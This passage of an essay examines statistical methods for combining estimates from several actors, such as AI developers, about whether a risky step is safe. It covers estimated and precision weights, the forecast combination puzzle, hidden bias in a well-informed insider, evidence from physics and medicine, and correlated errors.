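Unlike ideal weights, estimated weights don't always beat using one source alone. Graybill and Deal claimed that their estimator has a smaller variance than either source's mean, whatever the true variances, if and only if each source has at least 11 measurements. According to Kubokawa, Khatri and Shah corrected this in 1974 by adding the case where one source has 10 measurements and the other at least 19. Norwood and Hinkelmann extended the condition to any number of sources in *Estimating the Common Mean of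 Several Normal Populations* (1977). Every source must have at least 11 measurements, or one must have 10 and each of the others at least 19.

The number 11 comes from the case where one source is much noisier than the other. Let its variance be k times as large, with k very large, so that its ideal weight is about 1/k. Estimate each variance from m past errors. The noisy source's weight then averages about

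m/(m − 2) × 1/k,

and the square of its weight averages about

m(m + 2)/((m − 2)(m − 4)) × 1/k².

Giving the noisy source some weight reduces the pooled estimate's squared error by twice the average weight, but adds k times the average squared weight (both in units of the better source's variance). The reduction at least offsets the addition when (m + 2)/(m − 4) is no more than 2, so m must be at least 10. With repeated measurements, estimating the mean uses up one observation, so 11 are needed. With errors measured against a known truth, there is no mean to estimate, so ten resolved questions per actor are enough.

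With shorter records, the noisy source occasionally looks precise by luck and receives far too much weight. This is rare but causes large errors. *Performance of the Graybill-Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion*, by Nie, Sinha and Hedayat, cites a result for a criterion that ignores the size of errors and favors whichever estimate is closer to the truth more than half the time. By that criterion, five measurements from each of two sources are enough. The stricter standard seems right to me for a step that could end in catastrophe, because the size of the error matters there.

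Beating a single actor is a low bar if the group can also take a simple average, which needs no record. Rubin and Weisberg, in *The variance of a linear combination of Independent estimators using estimated weights*, give the exact cost of estimating the weights, provided that errors in the weights are independent of errors in the current estimates. If w_i is the ideal weight of actor i and ŵ_i is the estimated one, the pooled estimate's variance is

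ideal variance × [1 + sum over i of the average of (ŵ_i − w_i)²/w_i].

For two equally noisy actors with m resolved questions each, the increase is 1/(m + 1). The table shows how much estimated weights change the mean squared error compared with a simple average.

| Resolved questions per actor | Equally noisy | One variance twice the other | One variance four times the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
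| 5 | +17% | +4% | −25% |
| 10 | +9% | −3% | −31% |
| 30 | +3% | −8% | −35% |
| Variances known exactly | 0% | −11% | −36% |

Even five questions each are well worth using for B and C. When actors' variances differ by a factor of two, thirty questions give only an 8% improvement.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to combine two forecasts using the weights that minimise the squared error. Economists later kept finding that a plain average did as well or better, and Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

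The usual explanation for the poor results, from Smith and Wallis's *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), is error in weights estimated from limited data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that an estimated weight is often further from the ideal one than an equal weight would be. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the weight is independent of the two forecasts, estimating it raises the combined forecast's variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. If the same data produce both the weight and the forecasts, the combination can also be biased even when neither forecast is.

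Claeskens and colleagues tested this in a million simulations, each with two forecasts and weights estimated from 30 observations. When the two forecasts were about equally good, Bates and Granger's full formula, which also estimates how the forecasts' errors are correlated, gave a variance 3–4% higher than equal weights. Weights based on the variances alone raised it by about 1% at most. When one forecast's variance was 2.3 times the other's, both methods beat equal weights, by 14% and 16%. Smith and Wallis likewise recommend leaving the correlations out when estimating weights.

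So the puzzle is mainly about forecasters who are nearly equal in precision, for whom unequal weights offer little gain. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before a test can distinguish the resulting forecasts. Smith and Wallis concluded that, in one well-known example, equal weights won by a margin with "no practical significance". A, B and C differ fourfold and sixteenfold in variance, so the puzzle is not a good reason to use equal weights for a group like theirs.

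Hendry and Clements show that a simple average may also beat estimated weights when the process being forecast shifts abruptly, because the records then reflect conditions that no longer hold. This explanation is more worrying for AI, since an actor that judged the last generation of systems well may have relied on tests that don't work on the next.

The group can also compromise between estimated and equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this research, describes a trade-off between ignoring real differences, as equal weights do, and picking up accidental ones, as estimated weights do. One way to balance the two is to move the estimated variance ratio part of the way towards 1. With ten resolved questions per actor, chance alone gives the logarithm of that ratio a variance of about 0.44. If the group expected ratios of around 4 before it saw any records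 (a variance of 1.92 for the logarithm), it should keep 1.92/(1.92 + 0.44), or 81%, of the observed logarithm. An observed ratio of 4 then becomes 3.1. If it expected ratios of around 1.5, it should keep only 27%, which reduces an observed ratio of 4 to about 1.5.

### Weights that beat a simple average

In Roger Cooke's method for expert panels, the organisers create a record by asking each expert some test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. They then weight the experts' answers to the real questions by how well each expert did on the test. Researchers have used such weights for risks ranging from volcanic eruptions to nuclear power. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) reports that comparisons by Clemen (2008) and by Lin and Cheng (2009) generally favoured Cooke's weights over both equal weights and the best single expert.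 Such a comparison is fair only if the weights are tested on questions that were not used to set them.

Budescu and Chen also report two criticisms of weighting people by their answers to test questions. Different ways of scoring the answers can lead to different weights. Soll and Larrick (2009) also argue that such schemes tend to put most of the weight on a few people, which does harm if skill at the test questions doesn't carry over to the real ones. This is a serious problem for estimates of AI catastrophe, because the organisers can only set test questions on other subjects.

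Budescu and Chen's own method weights judges by how much they improve the crowd's forecasts of events that have since resolved, so it needs no separate test questions. It scores the crowd's average forecast for each event with and without each judge, and the average difference is that judge's contribution. Judges who make the crowd's forecasts worse get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their contributions.

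They tested this on forecasts from a website where volunteers gave probabilities for current events. They used 104 events and the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten of them, and predicted each event with weights based on the other 103. On a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 75, a simple average scored 83.7 and contribution weights scored 88.3. An equally weighted average of only the 220 volunteers with positive contributions scored 86.5, so more than half of the improvement came from excluding the other volunteers.

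Weighting the judges by their own past scores did worse than the simple average, at 77.4, or 80.1 when only the top 220 counted. Budescu and Chen explain that judges tend to be right together on easy events and wrong together on hard ones, so their individual scores are a poor guide to who knows more. A judge earns a high contribution mainly by being right when most of the others are wrong. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so someone who chose easy ones would have a good score without much skill.

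Predicting an event from the other 103 lets the weights depend on later events, whose outcomes a real forecaster couldn't know. Budescu and Chen therefore also tested the method on 90 new events, updating the weights only as each event resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.9 and the simple average 83.6, and the weights did better on 71 of the 90 events. But on the 16 economic events the weights did worse, scoring 78.6 while the simple average scored 83.7.

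Contribution weights helped less with professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. For inflation, the simple average scored 57.9, barely above the 57.2 for calling every outcome equally likely, and contribution weights raised the score to 61.0. For economic growth, both methods scored below that baseline, because the forecasters had almost no knowledge that any weighting could use. The best inflation score, 62.6, came from weighting the top six contributors equally, but Budescu and Chen chose six by trying every group size on the same data.

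### The lone optimist

Contribution weights can only be calculated from events that have resolved, and no AI catastrophe has. Even if the actors have no useful record and each has made only one estimate, the estimates still carry some information about whose are noisier.

Suppose three actors each estimate V with a standard deviation of either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and every value of V is equally likely beforehand. The actors report −1, −0.5 and +3. The simple average is +0.5, so the step would go ahead.

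Each actor may be precise or noisy, which makes eight combinations. For any one of them, the precisions are known, so the best estimate M is the precision-weighted average. The probability of the combination is proportional to

(1/(σ₁σ₂σ₃)) × (1/√P) × exp(−Q/2),

where P is the total precision and Q is the sum of each precision times the squared distance between that actor's report and M. The last factor is small when the reports lie too far apart for the assumed noise. The first factor counts against assuming more noise than the reports require.

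| Who is noisy | Probability | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the optimist | 36% | −0.55 |
| The optimist and the actor at −1 | 19% | −0.23 |
| The optimist and the actor at −0.5 | 16% | −0.59 |
| All three | 13% | +0.50 |
| Both pessimists but not the optimist | 10% | +2.32 |
| Any other combination | 6% | +0.90 |

The optimist is noisy in the first four rows, and their combined probability has risen from 50% to 84%. The probability-weighted average of the pooled estimates is about +0.01, so the case for the step has almost disappeared, even though nobody has learned anything new about the step itself.

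The step has a 57% chance of being harmful. The average is +0.01 only because there is a 10% chance that the optimist is the one precise actor and the step is very good. Without that row, the average would be −0.24.

An actor can apply some of this reasoning without seeing anyone else's estimate. If V is −1, a precise actor's estimate is positive 16% of the time and a noisy actor's 37% of the time. So 70% of the actors who want to take this harmful step are noisy, although only half of all actors are. An actor that is the only one in favour should lower its estimate of its own precision as well as its estimate of the step's value.

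### When the lone actor knows something

The calculation started from even odds that the optimist was noisy. The three reports multiply those odds by about 5.3, but other evidence can outweigh that. Suppose only the optimist has run the relevant tests, so everyone thought it 90% likely to be precise before seeing the reports. After the reports, it is still 63% likely to be precise, the pooled estimate is +1.0, and the step should go ahead. If an actor's standard deviation is already firmly established, its disagreement with the others is not evidence that it is noisy, and ordinary precision weights apply.

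The inference also requires the other two actors to have formed their estimates independently. If both pessimists relied on the same report, we can learn little about the optimist from their agreement. The inference also requires at least three actors, because with only two we can't tell whose error caused the gap between their estimates.

Here the lone optimist's reasons matter more than its number. If it has found a safeguard unknown to the others, it can describe the safeguard and let them check it. If it can only say that its overall judgement is more favourable, it gives them no reason to move from even odds. The same holds for a lone pessimist. With every sign reversed, the pooled estimate of −3, +0.5 and +1 is −0.01, so a warning that nobody can check also loses most of its effect.

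### Medians and heavy tails

Assuming that actors' standard deviations are either 1 or 3 works poorly when a report is extreme. If the optimist reports +10 instead of +3, even a standard deviation of 3 makes such a large error very unlikely. The model therefore shifts towards the explanation that all three actors are noisy and the truth lies somewhere between their reports. This explanation gets a probability of 45%, so the extreme report regains its influence.

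A heavy-tailed model avoids this by allowing for occasional enormous errors. A standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls off so slowly that its variance is infinite. Using it means assuming that an actor's variance could be any size. The table compares it, with a scale of 1, to the other rules when two actors report −1 and −0.5.

| Third actor's report | Simple average | Standard deviation 1 or 3 | Cauchy errors | Median |
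| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3 | +0.50 | +0.01 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
| +6 | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| +10 | +2.83 | +1.31 | −0.39 | −0.50 |

With Cauchy errors, the third report gets less weight as it becomes more extreme, and the pooled estimate moves towards the average of the other two. An actor that wants the step to happen therefore cannot force it by reporting a huge number, but the group would also ignore a +10 that was true.

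The median doesn't require variances or a model of the errors. It gives the same verdict as a majority vote, so for A, B and C it does better than the simple average but worse than ideal weights.

Louati (2025), in *Performance of the empirical median for location estimation in heteroscedastic settings*, works out what the median can guarantee when n sources have different, unknown standard deviations. Apart from a constant factor and the level of confidence required, its error is

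√n / (sum of 1/σ_i over all sources except roughly the √n most precise).

A very noisy source adds almost nothing to the sum, so it does little harm. The result doesn't require finite variances, so it also covers heavy-tailed errors. But the formula leaves out the √n most precise sources, so making them even more precise would not improve the guarantee. Suppose five of 101 actors give estimates that are exactly right and the other 96 are very noisy. The median is exactly right only when the noisy estimates split almost evenly around the truth, which happens about 39% of the time.

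### Looking for the precise sources

Anyone looking at those 101 estimates would notice five identical numbers. Several methods formalise this by searching for the tightest cluster of estimates. Unlike the median, they are weakest when all the sources are equally noisy, because the tightest cluster is then partly due to chance and its midpoint is less accurate than a simple average.

Compton and Valiant (2023), in *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances*, gave a method that handles both situations. It looks for a point with about as many estimates just below it as just above it, where moving the point slightly to either side upsets the balance. Near the true value, a small step to the right leaves noticeably more estimates on the left, but where estimates are thinly and evenly spread, the same step barely changes the balance. The method repeats this check with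 windows of many widths because the width of the cluster of precise estimates isn't known in advance.

To measure performance, Compton and Valiant assume that m of the n sources have standard deviations of at most 1, that nobody knows which ones, and that the rest can be arbitrarily bad. Their method needs m to be only about the fourth root of n before the error becomes small, whereas earlier methods needed around √n. With 10,000 sources, that means about 10 good ones instead of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are good, their formula gives an error of about 0.05, while someone who knew which ones were good could get 0.03. No method can do much better, and *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) describes this version of the problem as essentially solved when the sources estimate a single number.

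These guarantees apply to large crowds, not to a handful of AI companies. With three actors, the tightest cluster is the two closest estimates, and two noisy actors can easily agree by chance.

Compton and Valiant also show that a method that doesn't know the variances can come close to the accuracy of one that does if every source estimates two separate quantities, with independent errors and the same standard deviation for both. A small group could try this, since a source that is far from the others on both questions is probably noisy. In the example with −1, −0.5 and +3, suppose the actors also estimate an unrelated quantity and the optimist is just as far from the same two actors. The probability that the optimist is noisy rises from 84% to 95%, and the pooled estimate of the step falls from +0.01 to −0.29. The second question can be about anything, as long as the actors are about as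 reliable on it as they are on the step.

But the guarantee doesn't cover the precision of the best source, because no other source is precise enough to confirm it. Among A, B and C, the best source is A, which supplies most of the group's precision. The estimates alone can show that C is noisy, but showing how precise A is requires a record, or tests that the other sources can inspect.

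## When the most precise estimator is biased

A's tests may agree closely with one another and still all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose A's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 but are 1 too high on average, perhaps because every test makes the step look safer than it is. B's estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 1. Precision weighting gives A 80% of the weight and B 20%, so the pooled estimate is 0.8 too high on average.

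| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) fails to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | almost never |
| A decides | 50% | almost never |
| Both act on the precision-weighted average | 33% | almost never |
| Both act on the simple average | 19% | 0.4% |
| B decides | 16% | 16% |
| Both subtract A's bias, then use precision weights | 1.3% | 1.3% |

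A is just as useful despite its bias if the group knows what the bias is. Otherwise, a group that weights the estimates by precision will allow the harmful step twice as often as it would by relying on B alone.

Precision weights depend only on how consistent a source is, so the less noisy a biased source becomes, the more of its bias enters the pooled estimate. If A's standard deviation were 2, its weight would be 20% and the harmful step would go ahead 19% of the time. As A runs more tests and its standard deviation falls to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, its weight rises to 50%, 80% and 94%, and the harmful step goes ahead 24%, 33% and 40% of the time. If A were unbiased, the same extra testing would reduce how often the step goes ahead from 13% to almost never.

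### Effective variance

A's total error is its bias, b, plus a random error that averages zero. If A's weight is w, the error of the pooled estimate is w times A's total error plus (1 − w) times B's random error. As before, the cross-products average out when we square this, which leaves

mean squared error = w²(σ_A² + b²) + (1 − w)²σ_B².

When source A has bias b, the best weights come from the formula for unbiased sources, with A's variance σ_A² replaced by its effective variance, σ_A² + b². Each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its effective variance. A's effective variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is larger than B's variance of 1, so A gets 44% of the weight and B gets 56%.

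With precision weights, the mean squared error is 0.2 + 0.64b². With equal weights it is 0.3125 + 0.25b², and without A it is 1. Precision weights do worse than equal weights once the bias passes 0.54, and worse than dropping A once it passes 1.12. A bias of 0.54 is about as large as A's standard deviation, so nobody could detect it from a single estimate.

If the group chooses the weights well, A always keeps some weight. Its best weight is 1/(1.25 + b²), which is still about 10% when the bias b is 3. This is because a very small weight w on A adds only w² times A's effective variance to the error, while removing about 2w times B's variance.

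The average squared error on resolved questions estimates the effective variance, which already includes squared bias, so a group that takes its weights from those errors should not add the bias again. Repeated tests by A alone show only the scatter, and a group that uses them should add an allowance for squared bias.

Effective variance ignores the direction of the bias, which is right only if the group doesn't know the direction. If A's bias is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the harmful step goes ahead 9% of the time with the best weights, compared with 16% if B decides alone. If the bias is always +1, the step goes ahead 18% of the time with the same weights, slightly more often than if B decides alone. When the group has some idea of the direction, it should subtract its best guess of the bias from A's estimate and add to A's noise variance only the variance of its remaining uncertainty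 about the bias.

The formula also changes if B is biased. The error then includes the cross-product of the two biases, unless the group has no reason to expect them to point the same way.

### When precision weights survive bias

A theorem in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, which Klein and Sprenger (2015) published as *Modelling Individual Expertise in Group Judgements*, covers groups in which any member may be biased. They have in mind honest people whose training or experience pulls their estimates one way, such as an environmentalist and a company employee assessing the same development. Let c_i be each member's weight and B_i its bias. Suppose the weights already meet one of the two conditions that make them better than a simple average for unbiased members. They remain better if

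(sum of c_iB_i)² < (sum of B_i/N)²,

that is, if weighting makes the group's overall bias smaller. Weighting does worse than a simple average if

(sum of c_iB_i)² > (sum of B_i/N)² + (sum of σ_i²)/N².

When only A is biased, precision weights always increase the overall bias, from 0.5b to 0.8b, so the first condition never holds. The second condition holds once b exceeds 0.90. The true crossover is 0.54, because the second condition leaves out the noise that remains in the weighted average, so the theorem doesn't determine which weights are better when b is between 0.54 and 0.90.

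A corollary deals with members who are all biased in the same direction. The manuscript says in words that weighting beats a simple average when less biased members are also more consistent. But its formula reverses the inequality, giving the larger weights to the more biased members. The formula can't be right, because A with a bias of +1 and B with none would satisfy it, and precision weights then have a mean squared error of 0.84, against 0.56 for equal weights. The version in words is correct. For example, if A's bias is +0.5 and B's is +1, precision weights reduce the overall bias from 0.75 to 0.6 and the mean squared error from 0.88 to 0.56.

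Weighting estimates by precision is safe if the most consistent actor is also the least biased. This is plausible when careful work produces both consistency and low bias, but much less plausible when the actor is consistent because it has the most access to a system that it built and wants to release.

### A bias in a known direction

Suppose a source has no noise, and its bias is either 0 or +1. If it reports −0.2, the true value is −0.2 or −1.2, so the step is harmful either way. If it reports +0.6, the true value is +0.6 or −0.4, so the report alone doesn't settle whether to go ahead. With even odds on the bias and no other knowledge, the expected value is +0.1. With the earlier pessimistic prior (mean −0.5, variance 1), −0.4 becomes 1.8 times as likely as +0.6, and the expected value falls to −0.05. If a source can err only toward reassurance, its warnings are therefore convincing, but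 its reassurance settles the question only if it is strong enough (here, above +1).

The asymmetry is easier to measure when the source gives only a verdict. Suppose V is either +1 (a good step) or −1 (a harmful one). If B is unbiased, its verdict multiplies or divides the odds that the step is good by 5.3, as in the earlier vote. If B has a bias of +1, it returns "go ahead" for 97.7% of good steps and 50% of harmful ones, so a "go ahead" multiplies the odds by only 1.95. It returns "hold back" for 50% of harmful steps and only 2.3% of good ones, so a "hold back" divides the odds by 22.

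Calvert used this kind of reasoning in a 1985 model of political advice to conclude that a rational decision maker may do best to consult an adviser who shares their own leaning, even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value in itself. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a step is good, and that a harmful step would do as much harm as a good one would do good. A warning from an unbiased B can't change the decision, because it only lowers the odds that the step is good from 9:1 to 1.7:1. A warning from a B with a bias of +1 lowers them to 0.4:1, which is enough to stop the step. Consulting the biased B therefore prevents half of the harmful steps and blocks 2.3% of the good ones.

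The same biased adviser, B, is useless to someone who starts out cautious. If the step has a 25% chance of being good, a "go ahead" from an unbiased B raises the odds to 1.8 to 1, but one from the biased B raises them only to 0.65 to 1, still below even. A cautious decision maker would learn more from an adviser inclined to warn, whose rare reassurance would multiply the odds by 22. None of this matters if the adviser reports a number and the group knows its bias exactly, because the group can then subtract the bias.

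Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of a plan's harmful consequences, which a neutral adviser can't do. She thinks such advice matters most to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes.

A warning is strong evidence only if it goes against the source's interest in that particular step. A company that profits from its own release has a reason to play down the risk. The same company may profit if a rival delays, so its warning about the rival's system deserves no extra weight, though its reassurance about that system might deserve some. The factor of 22 also assumes that B warns only because of the evidence. If B also warns about 5% of the good steps it would otherwise approve, for unrelated reasons such as avoiding blame, the factor falls to about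 7.

### How often stated precision hides a bias

Physics is a good place to look for hidden bias because physicists routinely state the uncertainty of their measurements, and later measurements are usually better. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that the uncertainties stated for historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants consistently understated the actual errors. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, the share of new results that fell more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one ranged from about 10% to 40%, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the stated uncertainties had been right.

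If the errors followed a bell curve, these shares would mean the true standard deviations were 1.4 to 2.7 times the stated ones, and the effective variances 2 to 7.5 times. At the upper end, a source that claimed a standard deviation of 0.5, as A does, would really have one of 1.4. B would then be the better source if its claimed standard deviation of 1 is right.

One reason is the way physicists estimated their errors. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961) noted that laboratories often based these estimates on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such observations share any fault in the apparatus or the assumptions, as the readings from the scales with the 2 kg tray did. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912, he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. His result turned out 15 years later to be wrong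 by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations (Henrion and Fischhoff, reprinted 2002).

The speed of light is an even clearer case of a precise source misleading others. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes an experiment that Albert Michelson began in California in 1929 and two colleagues finished after his death. From almost 3,000 observations, they reported 299,774 km/s, and the physicist Raymond Birge put the uncertainty at 6 km/s, the most precise claim yet. In 1942 Birge combined this result with others, which agreed with it suspiciously well, and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The value accepted today is about 17 km/s higher, a gap of four standard deviations.

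The 1935 measurement of the speed of light was about 18 km/s too low, with a stated uncertainty of 6 km/s. If nearly all of that error was bias, the effective variance was about ten times the stated variance, and the result deserved about a tenth of the weight its stated variance implied. Birge had calculated the uncertainty from the observations he considered good. The standard deviation of all the observations was 13.3 km/s, and an 18 km/s error would have been unremarkable by that measure. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's plot of measurements from 1875 to 1958 and adds that the dip in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to suggest that the speed of light was changing.

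Medical trials have a similar problem. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, including 5,580 from meta-analyses by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. He compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by the pair's combined stated uncertainty.

| Field | Pairs differing by more than 2 | Pairs differing by more than 5 |
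| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Not every disagreement in medicine is an error. The largest disagreement was about fever after whooping cough vaccination, where the trials had studied different populations and defined minor reactions differently. But these figures may also understate the problem, because comparing two measurements can't reveal a bias they share.

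Some of the wrong results came with very small uncertainties. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 units with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31. If this result were averaged with a correct measurement that had an uncertainty of 3, it would get 93% of the weight.

Hidden errors should change the weights only if they change the ratios between the estimators' variances. If everyone's true variance is four times the stated one, the weights stay the same, although the pooled estimate should get less weight relative to the prior. If everyone instead has an independent hidden bias with a standard deviation of 1, the effective variances of A, B and C are 1.25, 2 and 5, and their weights become 53%, 33% and 13% instead of 76%, 19% and 5%.

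Bailey's data on nuclear lifetimes give some support to the second pattern. When the stated uncertainty was more than 0.5% of the value, measurements typically disagreed by about as much as it implied. When it was below 0.5%, the spread of disagreements was 1.9 times as wide as implied. The more precise measurements therefore overstated their precision more, as we would expect if effort can reduce noise but leaves hidden bias unchanged.

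A source's record in one field may not predict its reliability in another. Six leading national laboratories rarely disagreed widely when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but they did so much more often in chemical analyses, such as measuring mercury in salmon.

### Correcting, discounting or excluding the insider

A group that distrusts its best-informed member may discard its best evidence. A has run the most tests and knows the system best, and B's only advantage is being unbiased. The group can correct A's estimate by subtracting the expected bias, discount it by giving it less weight, or exclude it. Suppose the group expects A's bias to be +1 but isn't sure. The table gives the mean squared error of each approach under its best weights.

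| Standard deviation of A's possible bias around +1 | Correct, then weight | Discount only | Exclude A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1 |

Correction is best in every row and exclusion is worst, so the objection to excluding A is correct. But it is wrong if it means A should keep its full precision weight. With a standard deviation of 0.5 around +1, precision weights without correction have a mean squared error of 1, so the group gains nothing by consulting A.

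A precise source is also the easiest to correct. Suppose A has assessed one earlier question whose answer is now known. A's error on that question estimates its bias with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the group subtracts that error, A's effective variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5, and the harmful step goes ahead 4% of the time, compared with 16% if B decides. For C, whose noise has a variance of 4, a correction based on one question would add far more error than a bias of 1 causes. C would need more than four resolved questions before subtracting its average error helped.

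If the group trusts B to be unbiased, it can estimate A's bias even without resolved questions, by averaging the gap between A's and B's estimates on other questions. Five such questions are as useful as one resolved question. But if nobody knows which of the two is biased, the average gap only shows how much their biases differ.

Isaac defends precision on the related grounds that physicists can recalculate a precise result once they discover a systematic error, and that a precise instrument makes such an error easier to notice. The error in the accepted speed of light was discovered partly because Carl Aslakson, who used radar to measure distances for surveys, found that his results disagreed with distances surveyed on the ground. After checking for other faults, he calculated the speed that would make the distances match. It was 299,792.4 km/s, very close to the modern value. He needed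 both a precise instrument and known distances to check it against. An AI developer may have a precise way to estimate risk but no known values to check it against. Whether developers' estimates do lean towards reassurance is an empirical question.

Measurement scientists disagree about what to do when they have nothing to compare a measurement with. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this a dilemma of safety versus precision, because wider error bars are more likely to include the truth but make the measurement less informative. Isaac agrees with the international guidelines, under which scientists should list each source of uncertainty separately and not make large arbitrary additions for unknown errors. That format would suit A well, because the group could accept A's figure for noise and replace A's figure for bias. I would still add an allowance for errors nobody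 has thought of, since stated uncertainties in physics have usually been too small.

People can sometimes reduce a bias before they report an estimate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Such training may reduce honest mistakes, but it is unlikely to help with a bias that serves the interests of whoever reports the estimate.

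All three approaches assume the bias doesn't respond to the group's rule. If A learns the group will subtract 1, it can report an estimate 1 higher. If A learns the group has halved its weight, it can double its exaggeration. Any fixed positive weight then lets A push the pooled estimate as high as it likes, so excluding A becomes sensible after all.

When advisers choose strategically what to say, it is less obvious whom to exclude. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first stop consulting the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. The leader drops the informed adviser only at a higher level of bias. A plausible reason is that when the leader has no other advice, a lie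 may move the decision further than the adviser wants. A second opinion reduces the lie's effect, which makes lying more tempting. So adding a less biased estimator as a check on a better-informed one could make the better-informed one less honest, at least when the group can't verify what it reports.

If A can share its evidence, the group can use A's test results and leave out its verdict. If B receives A's sixteen test results from the earlier example, it can average them with its own four and draw its own conclusion, unaffected by A's optimism in interpreting them. But A may have run forty tests and shared only the sixteen most favourable. To prevent this, A has to commit to a list of tests before it sees any results, and B has to be able to check that the list is complete. If the tests themselves make the step look safer than it is, B's conclusion will be biased too, and B can find the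 fault only by examining how the tests work.

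## Errors that several estimators share

If B borrows A's tests and the tests are flawed, A's and B's errors will be correlated, meaning that when one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too high as well. The correlation, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion.

AI developers can easily share errors because they run the same public tests, hire researchers with the same training and face the same commercial pressure to release. They may also ask the same few AI models to analyse the evidence.

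One actor's mistake can also spread if it enters a record that everyone uses. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people estimate a room's temperature in groups of four. Over 25 rounds, each person saw a thermometer and the others' previous estimates. In some groups, the researchers altered each estimate separately for every person who saw it. In others, they altered it once before storing it, so several people could see the same wrong number. The alterations came from the same range in both cases, but groups that shared a wrong number spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value, even though they followed their peers no more closely than the other groups did.

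### Weights for two correlated estimates

The earlier derivation of precision weights relied on the cross-products of the errors averaging out to zero. With correlation r, the product of B's and C's errors instead averages rσ_Bσ_C, which is called their covariance. The pooled variance becomes

w_B²σ_B² + w_C²σ_C² + 2w_Bw_C × rσ_Bσ_C,

and it is smallest when

w_C = (σ_B² − rσ_Bσ_C) / (σ_B² + σ_C² − 2rσ_Bσ_C).

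For B and C, C's weight is (1 − 2r)/(5 − 4r), which is 20% when r is 0, zero when r is 0.5 and −33% when r is 0.8. At 0.5, C's estimate is equivalent to B's with extra noise added, so it is useless to anyone who already has B's. In general, the noisier actor's weight reaches zero when r equals the better actor's standard deviation divided by the noisier one's.

A negative weight on C means that the group should adjust B's estimate away from C's. Suppose r is 0.8, B reports +0.2 and C reports +2, so both favour the step. C's error tends to have the same sign as B's but be larger, so an estimate from C that is far above B's suggests that both are too high. On average, B's error is a third of the gap between the two estimates. The gap is 1.8, so the pooled estimate is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the group should not take the step. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) likewise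 explains negative weights as a correction for forecasts that overestimate or underestimate together.

The correction works only if the group knows r. The table shows how the pooled estimate of B and C changes with the correlation the group assumes.

| Correlation the group assumes | C's weight | Variance if the group is right | Variance if r is really 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.12 |
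| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.80 | 1.33 |

Even twenty resolved questions would leave r very uncertain. If its true value is 0.5, the estimate from twenty pairs of errors will usually fall between about 0.07 and 0.77. C's weight could then range from 18% to −28%, even if the group knows both variances exactly.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, found that this problem outweighed the benefit in practice. They combined forecasts of American GNP growth from four econometric models, using weights estimated from the previous 20 forecasts. Weights that allowed for correlation had a larger mean squared error than a simple average in seven of eight comparisons. For nominal GNP a year ahead, the error was 76.5, against 47.9 for the simple average. Weights that used the variances but ignored the correlations did about as well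 as the simple average.

The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this helps by making the weights more stable, although zero is an arbitrary cutoff and another one often does better. Negative weights also create a bad incentive when a group is deciding whether to take a risky step. If C has a weight of −33% and wants the step to go ahead, it can lower the pooled risk estimate by claiming that the step is more dangerous. A group that suspects a high correlation between B and C should therefore use B's estimate alone.

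### How many independent sources a group has

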